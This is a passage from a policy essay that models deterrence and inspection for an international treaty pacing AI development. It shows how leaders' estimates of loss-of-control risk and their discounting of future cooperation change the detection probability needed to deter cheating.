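Together, the two changes turn a hopeless inspection problem into a fairly ordinary one, though neither alone would make inspection easy. If the violator's leaders put the risk of disaster above about 15%, B would be negative, and they would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

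Some people who build these systems do take the risk seriously. According to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. In the same publication, Choussat and Khoja argue that the risk gives each government a selfish reason to make sure the other is not being reckless.

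But deterrence depends on what the potential violator believes. If its leaders put the chance of disaster at 1%, B is 84 and the required detection probability rises back to 82%. The governments most likely to run a secret project are probably those most confident they could control it.

The prospect of losing future cooperation also has limits as a deterrent. A leader who expects to lose power soon might discount the future at 50% a year, which would make the treaty worth only 10, again too little to deter a violation unless the risk of disaster was also high. And a country that expected a decisive advantage might not care about losing its rival's cooperation, because it would no longer need it. The prospect of future cooperation therefore deters violations that promise a modest lead better than those that promise a permanent one.

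Sharing evidence about loss of control could help as much as better inspections. In this example, convincing a rival's leaders that the risk is 10% rather than 1% cuts the required detection probability from 82% to 41%. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could be used to share such evidence, though each government might suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down.
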